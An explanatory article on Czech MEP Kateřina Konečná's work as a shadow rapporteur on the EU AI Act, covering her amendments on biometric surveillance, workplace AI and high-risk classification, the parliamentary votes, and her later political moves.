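# Kateřina Konečná and the EU AI Act

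## Who Konečná is and what her role on the AI Act was

Kateřina Konečná is a Czech Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. She was a shadow rapporteur for The Left, a parliamentary group, which means she followed the law and negotiated on the group's behalf. Above all, she wanted a wider ban on biometric surveillance (the use of AI to recognise people by their faces or other bodily features) and stronger protection for workers whose employers manage them with AI. The main record of her demands is 368 amendments and a plenary speech on 13 June 2023.

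Konečná was then the leader of the Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia (KSČM). She has since left both the KSČM and The Left, and in October 2026 she announced that she was moving to Patriots for Europe, a right-wing nationalist group.

### Political career

Konečná entered the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Czech parliament, in 2002 as a non-party candidate. In 2004 she sat in the European Parliament for a few weeks as one of the temporary members who held the Czech seats between the country's accession and its first European election. She joined the KSČM in 2005 and has been an MEP continuously since July 2014. The KSČM chose her as its leader on 23 October 2021, six months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so she led the party through almost all of the negotiations.

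In June 2024 she won re-election as the lead candidate of Stačilo! ("Enough!"), an alliance that included the KSČM. She then sat as a non-attached member, without a political group, instead of returning to The Left. Her European Parliament profile, *Kateřina KONEČNÁ*, still listed that status in April 2026, along with her party and her full membership of the internal market committee. Roman Roun succeeded her as KSČM leader on 30 May 2026, after Stačilo! had missed the 5% threshold in the Czech election of October 2025.

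On 21 October 2026 Konečná announced that she had joined Patriots for Europe. Radio Prague International reported in *Parlement européen : la communiste tchèque Kateřina Konečná rejoint les Patriotes pour l'Europe* (2026) that she said her votes had coincided with that group's more often than with any other's. She added that she had hoped in 2024 for a new group of the "conservative left", but that almost halfway through the term it was clear there would be none. According to Novinky.cz's *Konečná přestupuje k Patriotům*, she also felt that having no group limited her in pursuing her programme, but none of these reasons concerns AI.

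It is not entirely clear whether the Patriots group has formally admitted her, so it is safer to say that she has announced she is joining. Speaking in the Chamber of Deputies on 22 October, the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, whose party ANO has seven MEPs in the group, defended her entry. He cited shared views on sovereign states, illegal migration and the present form of the EU's Green Deal. But he also said the Patriots had yet to vote on her, as Májek (2026) reported in *Babiš ve Sněmovně hájil vstup Konečné k Patriotům*. Later coverage refers to her having joined, which could mean a completed vote or only her own announcement.

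Konečná had prepared her move to the Patriots in secret, without consulting her party's leadership, and some colleagues called it treacherous, according to Novinky.cz's *Konečná je zrádce, zní z KSČM*. Milan Krajča, a vice-chair of the KSČM, objected that the Patriots bring together right-wing anti-communists. Roun also disagreed with her decision, but more mildly. On 4 November, Konečná gave up her party membership after 21 years. She wrote that she did not want the "lynching" started by some unsuccessful officials to fall on the whole party, as Machová (2026) reported in *Europoslankyně Konečná po vstupu do Patriotů odchází z KSČM*. Roun said that Konečná would keep defending the KSČM's programme in the European Parliament and did not intend to join another party.

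### The Act's levels of risk

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into levels by the harm they could do and sets rules for each level. The table shows what the Commission put at each level in its proposal of 21 April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from Parliament's research service, summarises the proposal.

| Level of risk | What the Commission placed there | Consequence |
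|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; exploiting vulnerable groups, such as people with disabilities; social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Prohibited practice under Article 5 |
| High | Safety components of products such as cars, lifts and medical devices; systems in eight listed areas, among them biometric identification, employment, education, law enforcement and border control | Allowed, subject to a set of duties |
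| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition, sorting people into categories by biometric data | Duty of transparency |
| Low or minimal | Everything else | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

The duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, the quality of training data, human oversight and cybersecurity, among other things. Before selling such a system, its provider would have to show that the system complies. For most of the eight listed areas, the Commission would accept the provider's own assessment. Only biometric identification would need a check by an outside body.

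Most arguments about the Act were about where a use belongs in this table and how heavy the duties at its level should be. The Commission had spread facial recognition, for example, over three levels. Live use by police in public places was prohibited, but member states could authorise it for important security reasons. Uses outside policing, such as in public transport or schools, could go ahead as high-risk systems. Software that used faces only to sort people into categories carried a duty of transparency and little else. Konečná proposed amendments to make these rules stricter by moving uses up a level, deleting exceptions and adding duties.

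The final law keeps the four levels. It also adds separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots are built on (Madiega's briefing, fourth edition, September 2024).

### How the Act became law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on the same text. A committee prepares most of Parliament's position. Its rapporteur drafts a report with changes to the Commission's text, other members propose amendments, and the political groups negotiate compromises before the committee votes. The plenary, meaning all MEPs, can then adopt the result as Parliament's position.

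The next step is the trilogue, a series of closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament's position is only a starting point for these talks, so provisions it adopts in plenary can still be dropped. Both Parliament and the Council must approve the resulting text.

For the AI Act, this took more than three years. The Council settled its common position on 6 December 2022. Parliament's political groups reached a deal on 27 April 2023 after several months of internal negotiation (Agence Europe, *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*). In May, the committees approved the report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*, 2023). The plenary approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogue began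 the same month (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

The remaining dates are in EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the official log of the file. Parliament approved the negotiated text on 13 March 2024, and the Council on 21 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 13 June, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force that August.

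### Two committees, two shadow rapporteurs

Parliament initially lost more than half a year because its committees could not agree on which of them should handle the file. It first went to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), on 8 June 2021. The committees on legal affairs (JURI) and industry (ITRE) each challenged IMCO's lead, the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) asked to run the file jointly, and the culture committee (CULT) asked for a say over parts of it. IMCO's chair tried to keep the lead but could not reach an agreement. This account comes from IMCO's minutes for 1 December 2021, the European Parliament's *Πρακτικά, Συνεδρίαση της 1ης Δεκεμβρίου 2021* (2021).

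The proposal's content gave both IMCO and LIBE grounds to claim the lead. It rests on two articles of the EU treaties, one on the internal market and one on the protection of personal data. Much of it works like a product safety law, which is IMCO's field, but it also sets rules for when police may scan faces in the street, which is LIBE's. In October 2021 the chairs of Parliament's committees recommended that IMCO share the file with JURI and that LIBE have only a secondary part. Instead, IMCO and LIBE became joint lead committees, with a single report and a single vote. IMCO's rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and LIBE's was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The two committees planned their first joint debate for 25 January 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

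Konečná was working on the file before the committee arrangement was settled. The first edition of Madiega's briefing, from November 2021, lists IMCO as the provisional lead committee, Benifei as the only rapporteur, and one shadow rapporteur for each of five other groups, including Konečná for The Left. By the fourth edition, LIBE has joined IMCO, several groups have a second MEP listed, and The Left has two shadow rapporteurs, Konečná and Cornelia Ernst. Ernst, a German MEP, sat on LIBE, so she covered the file for that committee while Konečná covered it for IMCO.

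The subjects were not strictly divided between committees. A good part of Konečná's amendments concern police use of facial recognition, which would normally fall to LIBE.

The AI Act also appears in *40 Shadow reports of Kateřina KONEČNÁ* on Parltrack, an independent database built on Parliament's published records. Parltrack lists her amendments to the Act on a separate page. That page doesn't include her shadow role or plenary speech, but the omission is not evidence against either.

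### What she could and could not do

A shadow rapporteur's power comes mostly from taking part in the meetings where a report is discussed and negotiated. Each political group may name one to follow a report and look for compromises, and the group's other members, who cannot read every file, usually take their voting advice from that person. In committee, the shadow is often the only member who speaks for the group. IMCO's minutes record that in late 2021, when the pandemic had shortened meetings, only one member per group could speak on a report, normally the shadow. Shadow rapporteurs may also sit in Parliament's delegation to the trilogue, though the rapporteurs lead it.

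A shadow rapporteur cannot write the report, veto it or bind colleagues' votes. The rapporteurs can go ahead without a shadow's support if they find a majority among the other groups, and The Left was the smallest of the seven groups in that Parliament. Konečná held the stronger role herself in the same months, as IMCO's rapporteur on the Consumer Credit Directive, where she wrote the draft and other members tried to amend it. Benifei and Tudorache wrote the draft report on the AI Act.

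The negotiations among the groups left little public record. For example, Agence Europe reported in *AI Act MEPs fine tune their position ahead of a vote* that on 29 March 2023 the groups decided that everyone who uses a high-risk system should have to assess its impact first, including on fundamental rights. It is hard to tell from outside who pushed for this and who gave way. Konečná's amendments are better evidence of what she wanted, since she tabled them before the compromises, but they reveal little about her influence, because a demand that appears in the final text may have had many other supporters.

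Konečná tabled 368 amendments to the AI Act, according to Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Agence Europe reported that IMCO and LIBE debated some 3,000 amendments from all members on 30 June 2022. Dividing one figure by the other would not give her share, because her total includes amendments she tabled in the transport and tourism committee (TRAN).

TRAN had no vote on the report and could only send an opinion with suggestions to IMCO and LIBE. One of her transport amendments would have added a recital, a passage in a law's preamble that explains its aims but creates no duty by itself. In it, she called on providers and users of any AI system, whatever its level of risk, to document the resources it consumes, from design and training to the infrastructure it runs on, and their methods for reducing the impact of that consumption. The Commission had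 proposed no new obligations for minimal-risk systems.

Konečná had worked on AI before the AI Act. Parltrack's *69 Shadow opinions of Kateřina KONEČNÁ* lists earlier opinions on the ethics of AI, civil liability for the damage it causes and its military uses, as well as one on the AI Act.

A shadow rapporteur acts for a political group, so Konečná lost her eligibility for the role when she became non-attached in 2024. The EU has since reopened parts of its AI rules in an "omnibus" package meant to simplify digital law. Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists the LIBE shadow rapporteurs on the AI section as Pernando Barrena Arza of Spain for The Left and Jaroslav Bžoch, who is Czech like Konečná, for the Patriots.

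## The demand to ban biometric surveillance

The Commission proposed to ban biometric surveillance only when the police used it live in public places. It called the practice "remote biometric identification", meaning identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database.

The ban had three exceptions. Police could use biometric surveillance to search for potential victims of crime, including missing children, and to respond to a terrorist threat or certain other threats to people's lives or safety. They could also use it to look for suspects in 32 kinds of offence, taken from the EU's law on arrest warrants, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, unless the case was urgent, in which case approval could come later. Police also had to limit each use in time and place.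 The exceptions applied only in countries that wrote them into national law.

Konečná wanted to remove the exceptions and extend the ban to recorded footage, private companies and online spaces. She also wanted to ban software that reads emotions, sorts people by sensitive characteristics or predicts crime.

### Her amendments on identification

Amendment 1238 rewrites the ban in Article 5. It removes the words "real-time" and "for the purpose of law enforcement", so the ban would cover biometric identification by anyone, from a police force to a supermarket, whether live or from recordings. It also removes the clause that introduces the exceptions. Companies could no longer sell a system that someone might use for such identification in public places or online.

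Parltrack runs deleted and new words together without marking which is which, so the reader has to work out each change by comparing it with the Commission's text. This is easy for amendment 1238 but harder for amendment 469, which concerns the recital that lists the exceptions. Parltrack's copy of 469 adds nothing to the Commission's text, so Konečná must have cut something, most likely the exceptions themselves. Parltrack also leaves out co-signatories, so some of the amendments under her name may be joint ones.

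Konečná kept the Commission's reasons in two recitals but drew a stricter conclusion from them. The Commission wrote that live identification could make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling in public. In amendment 452, she added that such systems should therefore be prohibited. The Commission also classed both live and recorded identification as high-risk because inaccurate systems could discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. In amendment 550, she changed this to a prohibition. Amendment 485 deleted the recital on authorisation, which a ban without exceptions would not need.

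Other amendments close gaps in the definitions:

- **Online spaces.** The Commission counted only physical places as publicly accessible. Amendment 384 adds online spaces.
- **Capability.** The Commission's definition covered systems "for the purpose of" identifying people at a distance. Amendments 1054 and 1058 change this to systems "capable of" doing so. Otherwise a company could sell a camera system that recognises faces and maintain that it had a different purpose.
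- **Consent.** Under amendment 457, a system would count as remote if it could scan several people at once. Warning signs would make no difference, and neither would the fact that some people had registered their faces in advance.

### Emotions, categories and crime prediction

EU data protection law defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. Software that infers someone's mood from their face may not need to identify them, so rules that apply only to biometric data might not cover it. Konečná therefore added "biometrics-based data", which need not identify anyone, to the definitions of emotion recognition (amendment 1031) and biometric categorisation (1043). She also extended the definition of emotion recognition to include inferences about thoughts and states of mind, such as whether a person is lying.

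She wanted to ban both kinds of software, instead of imposing the transparency duty the Commission had proposed. Amendment 1321 bans emotion recognition altogether, while amendment 1293 allows it for health, research or "other exceptional purposes", with informed consent. Amendment 1327 bans sorting people by characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, disability or trade union membership. Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Act's treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022) noted that the EU's own data protection authorities had also called for a ban on sorting people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation.

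Amendment 584 moves a group of police uses of AI from high-risk to prohibited, and five amendments to Article 5 list them. Police could not use AI to assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim (1285), to detect lies or emotions (1294), to predict crimes from profiles or past behaviour (1302), to profile people during an investigation (1310), or to search large sets of data for hidden patterns about people (1314). Amendments 1310 and 1314 are very broad and could cover fairly ordinary data analysis in a murder or fraud case, where police are solving a crime, not predicting one. Konečná did exempt systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities.

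She also wanted to ban building face databases by scraping photos from social media or CCTV (1309), police use of private face databases (1312), and remote biometric identification in migration management, border surveillance and humanitarian aid (1320).

### The parallel versions and their origin

Some of her amendments are incompatible with the full ban. Amendments 453, 480 and 488 keep the Commission's recitals, including the conditions for police use, and extend them to online spaces. Amendments 1374 and 1392 do the same for the articles on authorisation. Amendment 485 deletes the recital on authorisation and 488 widens it, so Parliament could not sensibly adopt both.

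The milder versions were most likely a fallback in case the full ban failed. Another possibility is that she signed two drafts from within her group, since many of her amendments appear twice with tiny differences, such as "pre-enrolment" in one and "pre-enrollment" in the other. The full ban looks like her main demand because only it comes with an amendment to the prohibition itself. The online versions change the recitals and the procedure, and would have been incomplete on their own.

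That demand closely follows the position of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. In May 2022, the month before the committees debated the amendments, EDRi and its partners published *Joint civil society recommendations for an EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They called for a ban on live and recorded identification by anyone, in physical and online spaces, and on the sale of products for that purpose. They wanted new paragraphs on biometric databases and on services like Clearview AI, which sells face recognition based on photos from the internet. They also criticised the last part of the Commission's definition, under which a system counted as remote only if its user did not know in advance whether the person would be present. Konečná had an amendment on each of these points, and amendment 1058 appears to delete the disputed part of the definition.

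Konečná's amendments do not completely match the campaign's proposals. On emotion recognition, EDRi's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, an index of those proposals, describes a limited exemption for technologies that assist people with disabilities. Konečná's exemption in amendment 1293 is looser, and amendment 1321 has none. Still, her amendments are similar enough to the proposals that they are better evidence of what she was willing to sign than of her own reasoning.

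### Her public statements

Konečná's plenary speech of 13 June 2023 covered education and employment, including the monitoring of employees, but did not mention biometric surveillance in public places, according to the official record of the debate, the European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023). Cornelia Ernst, The Left's other shadow rapporteur, made the group's case on biometrics later in the debate, calling for a complete ban on facial recognition, both live and after the event. Ernst had also spoken for The Left, on behalf of both committees, when MEPs examined the amendments on 30 June 2022, according to minutes published by the European Parliament (2022).

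Konečná lent her name to the campaign. The programme in Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022) lists her and Ernst among ten MEPs from four groups who co-hosted an event in Parliament on 8 November 2022. The organisers wanted the ban to cover private as well as public actors, and border control as well as policing. Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate Party MEP who moderated the discussion, does not include Konečná among the speakers in his account, *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. He read out a statement from Ernst. Several of those present promised to reject any trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but Breyer's account does not link Konečná to that promise.

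### The case for a full ban and the case for exceptions

Supporters of a full ban argued that the systems make mistakes and put everyone under surveillance. Brando Benifei, IMCO's rapporteur, told the plenary that inaccuracy and discrimination were proven risks, especially for women, children and people who are not white. A camera used to find one person has to scan every face that passes, and EDRi argued that knowing this has a "chilling effect" on people's freedoms even if the police quickly delete everyone else's data.

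More accurate software would weaken the argument from error but not the argument from surveillance. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said at the November event that she could not accept such systems even if they never made an error. Amnesty International (2023) likewise said that no technical fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. Konečná uses both arguments in her amendments, citing error and discrimination in Amendment 550 and the feeling of constant surveillance in Amendment 452.

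The Commission and EDRi also disagreed about identifying people from recordings. The Commission considered live identification more dangerous because it has immediate consequences and leaves little time for checks. EDRi replied that the extra time makes identification from recordings worse. For example, the police could return to footage of a protest months later and work out who had attended.

The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and Parliament's largest, wanted to keep the Commission's exceptions. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch MEP, told the plenary that 76% of abducted children who die do so within three hours of disappearing, and that the police therefore need every available tool. Geoffroy Didier of France accused the left of putting ideology above safety. Javier Zarzalejos of Spain objected to the constant comparisons with China, arguing that the exceptions would operate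 under the European rule of law. Sara Skyttedal of Sweden said that the left's proposals would also prevent the use of AI to strengthen border surveillance.

Part of the industry agreed with the EPP's position. Eurosmart, a trade association for digital security companies, called the Commission's approach balanced in its *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). It recommended rejecting four amendments that would have completely banned live biometric identification by police. None of the four is on Parltrack's list of Konečná's amendments, but the objection applies equally to hers.

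### Would narrow exceptions stay narrow?

EPP members described the exceptions differently. Andreas Schwab of Germany said the group wanted only two, for missing children and terrorism. Lenaers and Didier also included serious crime, and Didier set the threshold at offences punishable by at least three years in prison.

The exception for suspects is the hardest to defend as narrow. The Commission admitted in its recital that live identification would be necessary to "highly varying degrees" for the 32 offences. According to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), the list would have allowed cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants. Breyer pointed out in the plenary debate that courts are always looking for thousands of people, so the police would always have someone to search for. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the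 conservative ECR group, shared the left's worry. He predicted that exceptions for terrorists and missing children would spread to serious crime and then to other suspects.

These objections have less force against a search for a missing child, which ends when the police find the child. But the cameras and software would have to be in place before the child disappeared. And although a court can limit whom the police look for and for how long, the system would still have to scan everyone in range during the search.

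### Do the systems work?

Neither side brought much evidence on this. Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but not that face recognition finds children faster. The EPP had more to prove because it was asking for permission to use an intrusive technology, but none of its speakers cited a case in which live face recognition had found a child or prevented an attack.

Breyer said that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist and that up to 99% of the people it flagged were innocent. He named no study. The figure could be that high even with quite accurate software, because almost everyone who passes a camera is innocent. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day, one of them is wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would produce about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one, though the system might still be useful because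 an officer could check each alert.

Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, made a weaker argument. He described a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers evaded an AI system with tricks such as somersaults and cardboard boxes, and concluded that criminals would always find a way to hide. He said the system failed because its training data contained nobody moving like that. That failure has little bearing on recognising faces in a station, and even less on finding a lost child who isn't trying to hide.

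### The votes of June 2023

The IMCO and LIBE committees had already rejected the EPP's amendment on live identification in a separate vote on 11 May 2023. The EPP did obtain a compromise that let the authorities identify people from recordings with a court's permission. The other groups were therefore surprised when it tabled its exceptions again a week before the plenary vote, as Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported. Schwab denied that the EPP had gone back on the deal, saying it had been open about its position from the beginning.

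On 14 June the plenary rejected the EPP's exceptions. According to EDRi, the majorities in the separate votes on biometrics ranged from 38 to 94 MEPs. The closest result would have changed if about 20 members had switched sides.

Attempts to make the text stricter also failed. One proposal to extend the bans to behavioural profiling of the kind France was planning for the 2024 Olympics lost by 27 votes. The plenary adopted the committees' text word for word, so it accepted none of the amendments Konečná and Ernst had tabled for the vote.

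Even so, Parliament's position contained much of what Konečná had asked for in 2022. It banned live identification in public places without exceptions. It also banned identification from recordings, except by law enforcement to prosecute serious crimes with a court's permission (Pingen, 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*). It banned predictive policing, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and categorisation by sensitive characteristics too.

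Parliament's position left gaps on recordings, emotion recognition and migration. It banned emotion recognition only by police, border authorities, employers and educational institutions, and classed other uses as high-risk. Amnesty International criticised Parliament for not banning discriminatory risk assessments of migrants or systems that forecast people's movements to stop them at the border. The trilogue weakened the ban on live identification, and the final law again allows exceptions for the police.

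### Example: cameras at a railway station

The table applies the three texts to a large station with cameras above the concourse. The column for Konečná uses her full-ban amendments.

| Use of the cameras | Commission, 2021 | Konečná's amendments, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police look for a missing child live | Allowed with authorisation, if national law provides for it | Banned | Banned |
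| Police look for a suspect live | Same, if the offence is on the list and carries a long enough sentence | Banned | Banned |
| The station's operator looks live for people it has barred | High-risk, but allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Police search recordings after a serious attack | High-risk, but allowed | Banned | Allowed with a court's permission |
| A shop sorts customers by apparent ethnic origin | Duty of transparency | Banned | Banned |
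| An advertising screen reads passengers' emotions | Duty of transparency | Banned | High-risk, but allowed |

A missing child is a difficult case for Konečná's position. Under her amendments, the police could not use face recognition to find the child, even in recordings. Under Parliament's position, they could search recordings if they were prosecuting an abduction, but probably not if the child had wandered off. Under either proposal, officers could still watch the footage themselves.

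None of the three texts would have banned a gate that compares a passenger's face with the photo in their own passport, because this checks one person against one record. Konečná's amendments would have banned a camera above the concourse that recognised registered season-ticket holders, even if every holder had agreed to it, because it would also scan everyone walking beside them.

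## Workers, high-risk systems and large technology companies

In her plenary speech for The Left on 13 June 2023, Konečná said the EU wanted to be the first in the world to have rules for AI but should be just as ambitious about protecting people. In her view, the text from the IMCO and LIBE committees fell short.

Konečná's main argument was that AI is always high-risk when it decides who gets into a school, rates job applicants or decides on dismissals. The committees' text did not automatically classify these uses as high-risk. She also objected that the text let employers use AI to monitor staff without their consent. She called this a "corporate dystopia" in which superiors follow employees' every step, and wanted it banned. According to the European Parliament's record of the debate, she made her support for the Act conditional on changes like these.

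### The test for "significant risk"

The Commission's proposal classed an AI system as high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III. The committees added the condition that the system must also pose a "significant risk" of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The plenary did not change the committees' wording, so Parliament's adopted text contains the test that Konečná criticised:

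1. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, checks whether Annex III lists its use.
2. If so, the provider judges how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm could be, and whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. A mild harm can count if it is likely to affect a group for a long time. The Commission would publish guidelines on this.
3. A provider that finds a significant risk must meet the duties for high-risk systems. One that finds none must send its reasons to the national supervisory authority, and a single page could be enough.
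4. The provider may start selling the system as soon as it has sent this notification. The authority has three months to object, and the provider can appeal.
5. If the authority does not object, the high-risk duties do not apply. The authority can still intervene later if the system presents a risk.

A provider that misclassified its system would face a fine if it sold the system before the three months were up, but would avoid that particular fine if it waited.

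Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, also concluded that being listed in Annex III no longer made a system high-risk by itself. But it pointed out that Parliament had added uses to the list, so the text was stricter than the Commission's in what it listed, though looser in how it classified those uses.

### Example: software that ranks job applications

Suppose a company sells software that scores CVs, and an employer interviews only the top 20 of 400 applicants. Annex III covers recruitment, so the software is high-risk if it also meets the condition in Article 6 that it poses a significant risk. The provider would find it hard to deny such a risk. Because of the scores, 380 people don't get an interview, and if the software has learned from past decisions that favoured men, it will put women at a disadvantage wherever employers use it. A recital in Parliament's text also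 supports high-risk status for recruitment systems because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods, but a recital cannot override the condition in Article 6.

The provider could still argue that the score is only advice and that a recruiter reads every application. If an understaffed authority let the three months pass, the provider would escape the high-risk duties. The applicants would also lose their right, under Parliament's text, to know when a high-risk system had helped to decide about them and to ask for an explanation.

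Konečná therefore described the text accurately. Classification was no longer automatic, and the company making the first judgement would save money by finding no risk. She did not mention that the company had to justify its judgement in writing, or that most software of this kind would probably have counted as high-risk anyway.

Her broader claim, that such uses are high-risk in every case, is harder to defend. A program that checks whether applicants for a driving job have attached a licence also filters applications, but its mistakes are easy to notice and correct. But a few unnecessary checks on harmless programs may be acceptable if they come with a rule that gives companies no room to argue for an exemption.

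### Monitoring without consent

Konečná was only partly right about monitoring. Parliament's text did not require employees' consent to it. The text treated software that monitors their performance or behaviour as high-risk, subject to the same test. But it did not override data protection law, and member states could keep or introduce rules that protected workers better. Parliament's ban on emotion recognition also applied at work.

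Benifei, IMCO's rapporteur, had told the plenary earlier in the debate that employers would have to discuss introducing AI with trade unions and inform the workers concerned. Workers could then object, but they would have no right to refuse. Such a right might not help much either, since workers who fear losing their jobs will usually agree to monitoring. That is a good argument for a ban, but it also means consent is a poor test of whether monitoring is acceptable.

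A complete ban would have drawbacks too. For example, it could cover a system that warns a bus driver who is falling asleep. Konečná seems to have accepted such uses in 2022, when her amendment 3086 classed AI that checks people's alertness for safety purposes as high-risk.

### Her amendments on work

Konečná's 2022 amendments were stricter on hiring than her speech. Amendments 1283 and 1341 on Parltrack's list would ban AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring. The ban on recruitment software also covers advertising vacancies. In the speech, she asked for a ban only on monitoring and for the strictest possible rules on the rest.

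Other amendments make sense only if AI at work stays legal. Amendment 1448 would keep everything in Annex III automatically classified as high-risk, and 1453 would add any AI that affects employees. They may have been a fallback, like her milder amendments on biometrics. The table compares her other main proposals on work with Parliament's position.

| Subject | Konečná's amendments, 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
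|---|---|---|
| Reasons for high-risk status | 564 adds workers' rights and makes clear that the Commission's list of uses at work is not complete | Adds workers' rights |
| A separate law | 567 commits the EU to considering a directive on AI at work, with impact assessments | Leaves the Commission free to propose one |
| Labour law, strikes and collective agreements | 900 and 901 protect them in an article | Protects them in a recital; an article allows laws and collective agreements that are better for workers |
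| Stricter national rules | 894 allows them to protect anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights | Allows them to protect workers |
| Employers' duties | 2034 requires them to consult unions, inform workers, have a person review decisions and check for discrimination every year | Requires them to consult unions and inform workers, according to Benifei |

The passage on strikes was already in the committees' report, which the European Parliament (2023) published in May, and it is almost identical to amendment 901. The EU's 2018 directive on posted workers contains the same clause, so the similarity does not show that Konečná influenced the wording. Still, the text she criticised in June included much of what she had wanted on labour law.

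Amendment 894 would have changed the Act more than the others. The Commission wanted one set of rules for the whole EU, so member states could add restrictions only where the Act allowed it. Amendment 894 would have let any country go further. Axel Voss, a German EPP member who had drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, told the plenary that the same rules must really apply throughout the EU, and that the EU should not repeat the mistakes of its data protection law. This objection is serious for a company that sells the same software in 27 countries. It has less force for labour law, which already differs from country to country and is where Parliament made its exception.

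Konečná also wanted stricter checks before a system reached the market. Amendment 1950 requires an independent body to assess every high-risk system. The European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) left most assessments to the providers, at least at first, because outside certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the different risks of AI. This seems a reasonable ground for delay, but the company selling the CV software would also have checked it. The same draft limited technical standards for AI at work to specifications and procedures, which would make it harder for standards bodies to settle questions about working conditions.

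### Schools, credit and migration

Konečná wanted to ban several uses of AI outside the workplace that the Commission had classed as high-risk. Amendment 556 would prohibit public authorities from using AI in the education of children, on the ground that it could exploit their vulnerability. Read literally, this would stop state schools, but not private ones, from using a maths program that adapts its exercises to each pupil. Her Amendment 3104 would class such programs as high-risk instead of banning them.

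Parliament took a more favourable view of AI in schools, adding a sentence on its importance for modernising education, but it also extended the high-risk category to software that monitors exams for cheating. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate MEP who had drafted the culture committee's opinion, said that faulty technology must not ruin students' future careers.

Amendment 570 would ban AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Commission had already acknowledged that a bad score can keep someone from getting a loan, a home or an electricity contract, and that scoring can perpetuate discrimination. Konečná kept this reasoning but replaced high-risk status with a ban. Lenders would still have to decide whom to lend to, however. Their staff would rely on their own judgement or a simpler formula, and either could also discriminate. The amendment gives no reason to think this would happen less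 often than with the software.

Amendment 593 says that governments must not use AI to evade the 1951 Refugee Convention, to return people to places where they face persecution, or to deny them safe and legal routes into the EU. It is only a recital, and amendment 1301 would have more effect. That amendment would ban the authorities from using AI to profile migrants or assess the risk they pose, except to find out what care and support they need. Parliament adopted no such ban. Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi noted in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) that it also did not prohibit AI that helps border forces push people back illegally.

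### Precaution, foreseeable use and the environment

Konečná told the plenary that the committees' text lacked precaution. The nearly identical Amendments 812 and 813 would base the whole Act on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before anyone has proved the harm. Amendment 1434 would apply this principle to classification by requiring a provider that is unsure whether its system is high-risk to treat it as high-risk. Under the committees' test, a provider in doubt could decide in its own favour and wait for an objection.

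She also wanted to replace "intended purpose" with "foreseeable uses" in the Act. The Commission used "intended purpose" to mean the use that the provider states in its instructions and advertising. Amendment 970 defines "foreseeable uses" as those that people can reasonably be expected to make of a system, and a series of other amendments makes the substitution.

Suppose a company sells a program for summarising documents, and employers start using it to sort CVs. Under the Commission's approach, the company could say that it had never sold recruitment software, whereas Konečná's approach would require it to consider what its customers were likely to do. Parliament kept the intended purpose as the basis for classification, but required providers of high-risk systems to take foreseeable misuse into account. Konečná's version closes a gap, but it is difficult to apply to a general tool. A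 chatbot can foreseeably be used to rank applicants, teach children and assess borrowers, so it could be high-risk in several ways at once.

Amendment 403, submitted to the IMCO and LIBE committees, repeats Konečná's transport committee proposal for environmental records on every AI system, even simple ones such as spam filters. Parliament's version would have required only providers of high-risk systems to record energy use, and providers of foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, to report the computing power and time needed for training.

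### Systems with more than 20 million users

In the transport committee, Konečná proposed that some systems should be high-risk because of their size. Under amendment 166, a system would qualify in any of three ways:

- More than 20 million EU citizens use it every month.
- Half the population of any one member state uses it every month.
- The organisations that use it have more than 20 million customers or beneficiaries between them whom it affects.

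The first threshold is less than 5% of the EU's population and would probably cover the largest search engines, social networks, navigation apps and translation services. The second is much lower in a small country. In Malta, about 270,000 users would be enough. The third would cover software that the public never sees, such as a fraud detection system that several large banks share. The amendment is based on a system's number of users, not the size of the company, so it would cover a small company with a popular app but might not cover a large technology company's specialist software.

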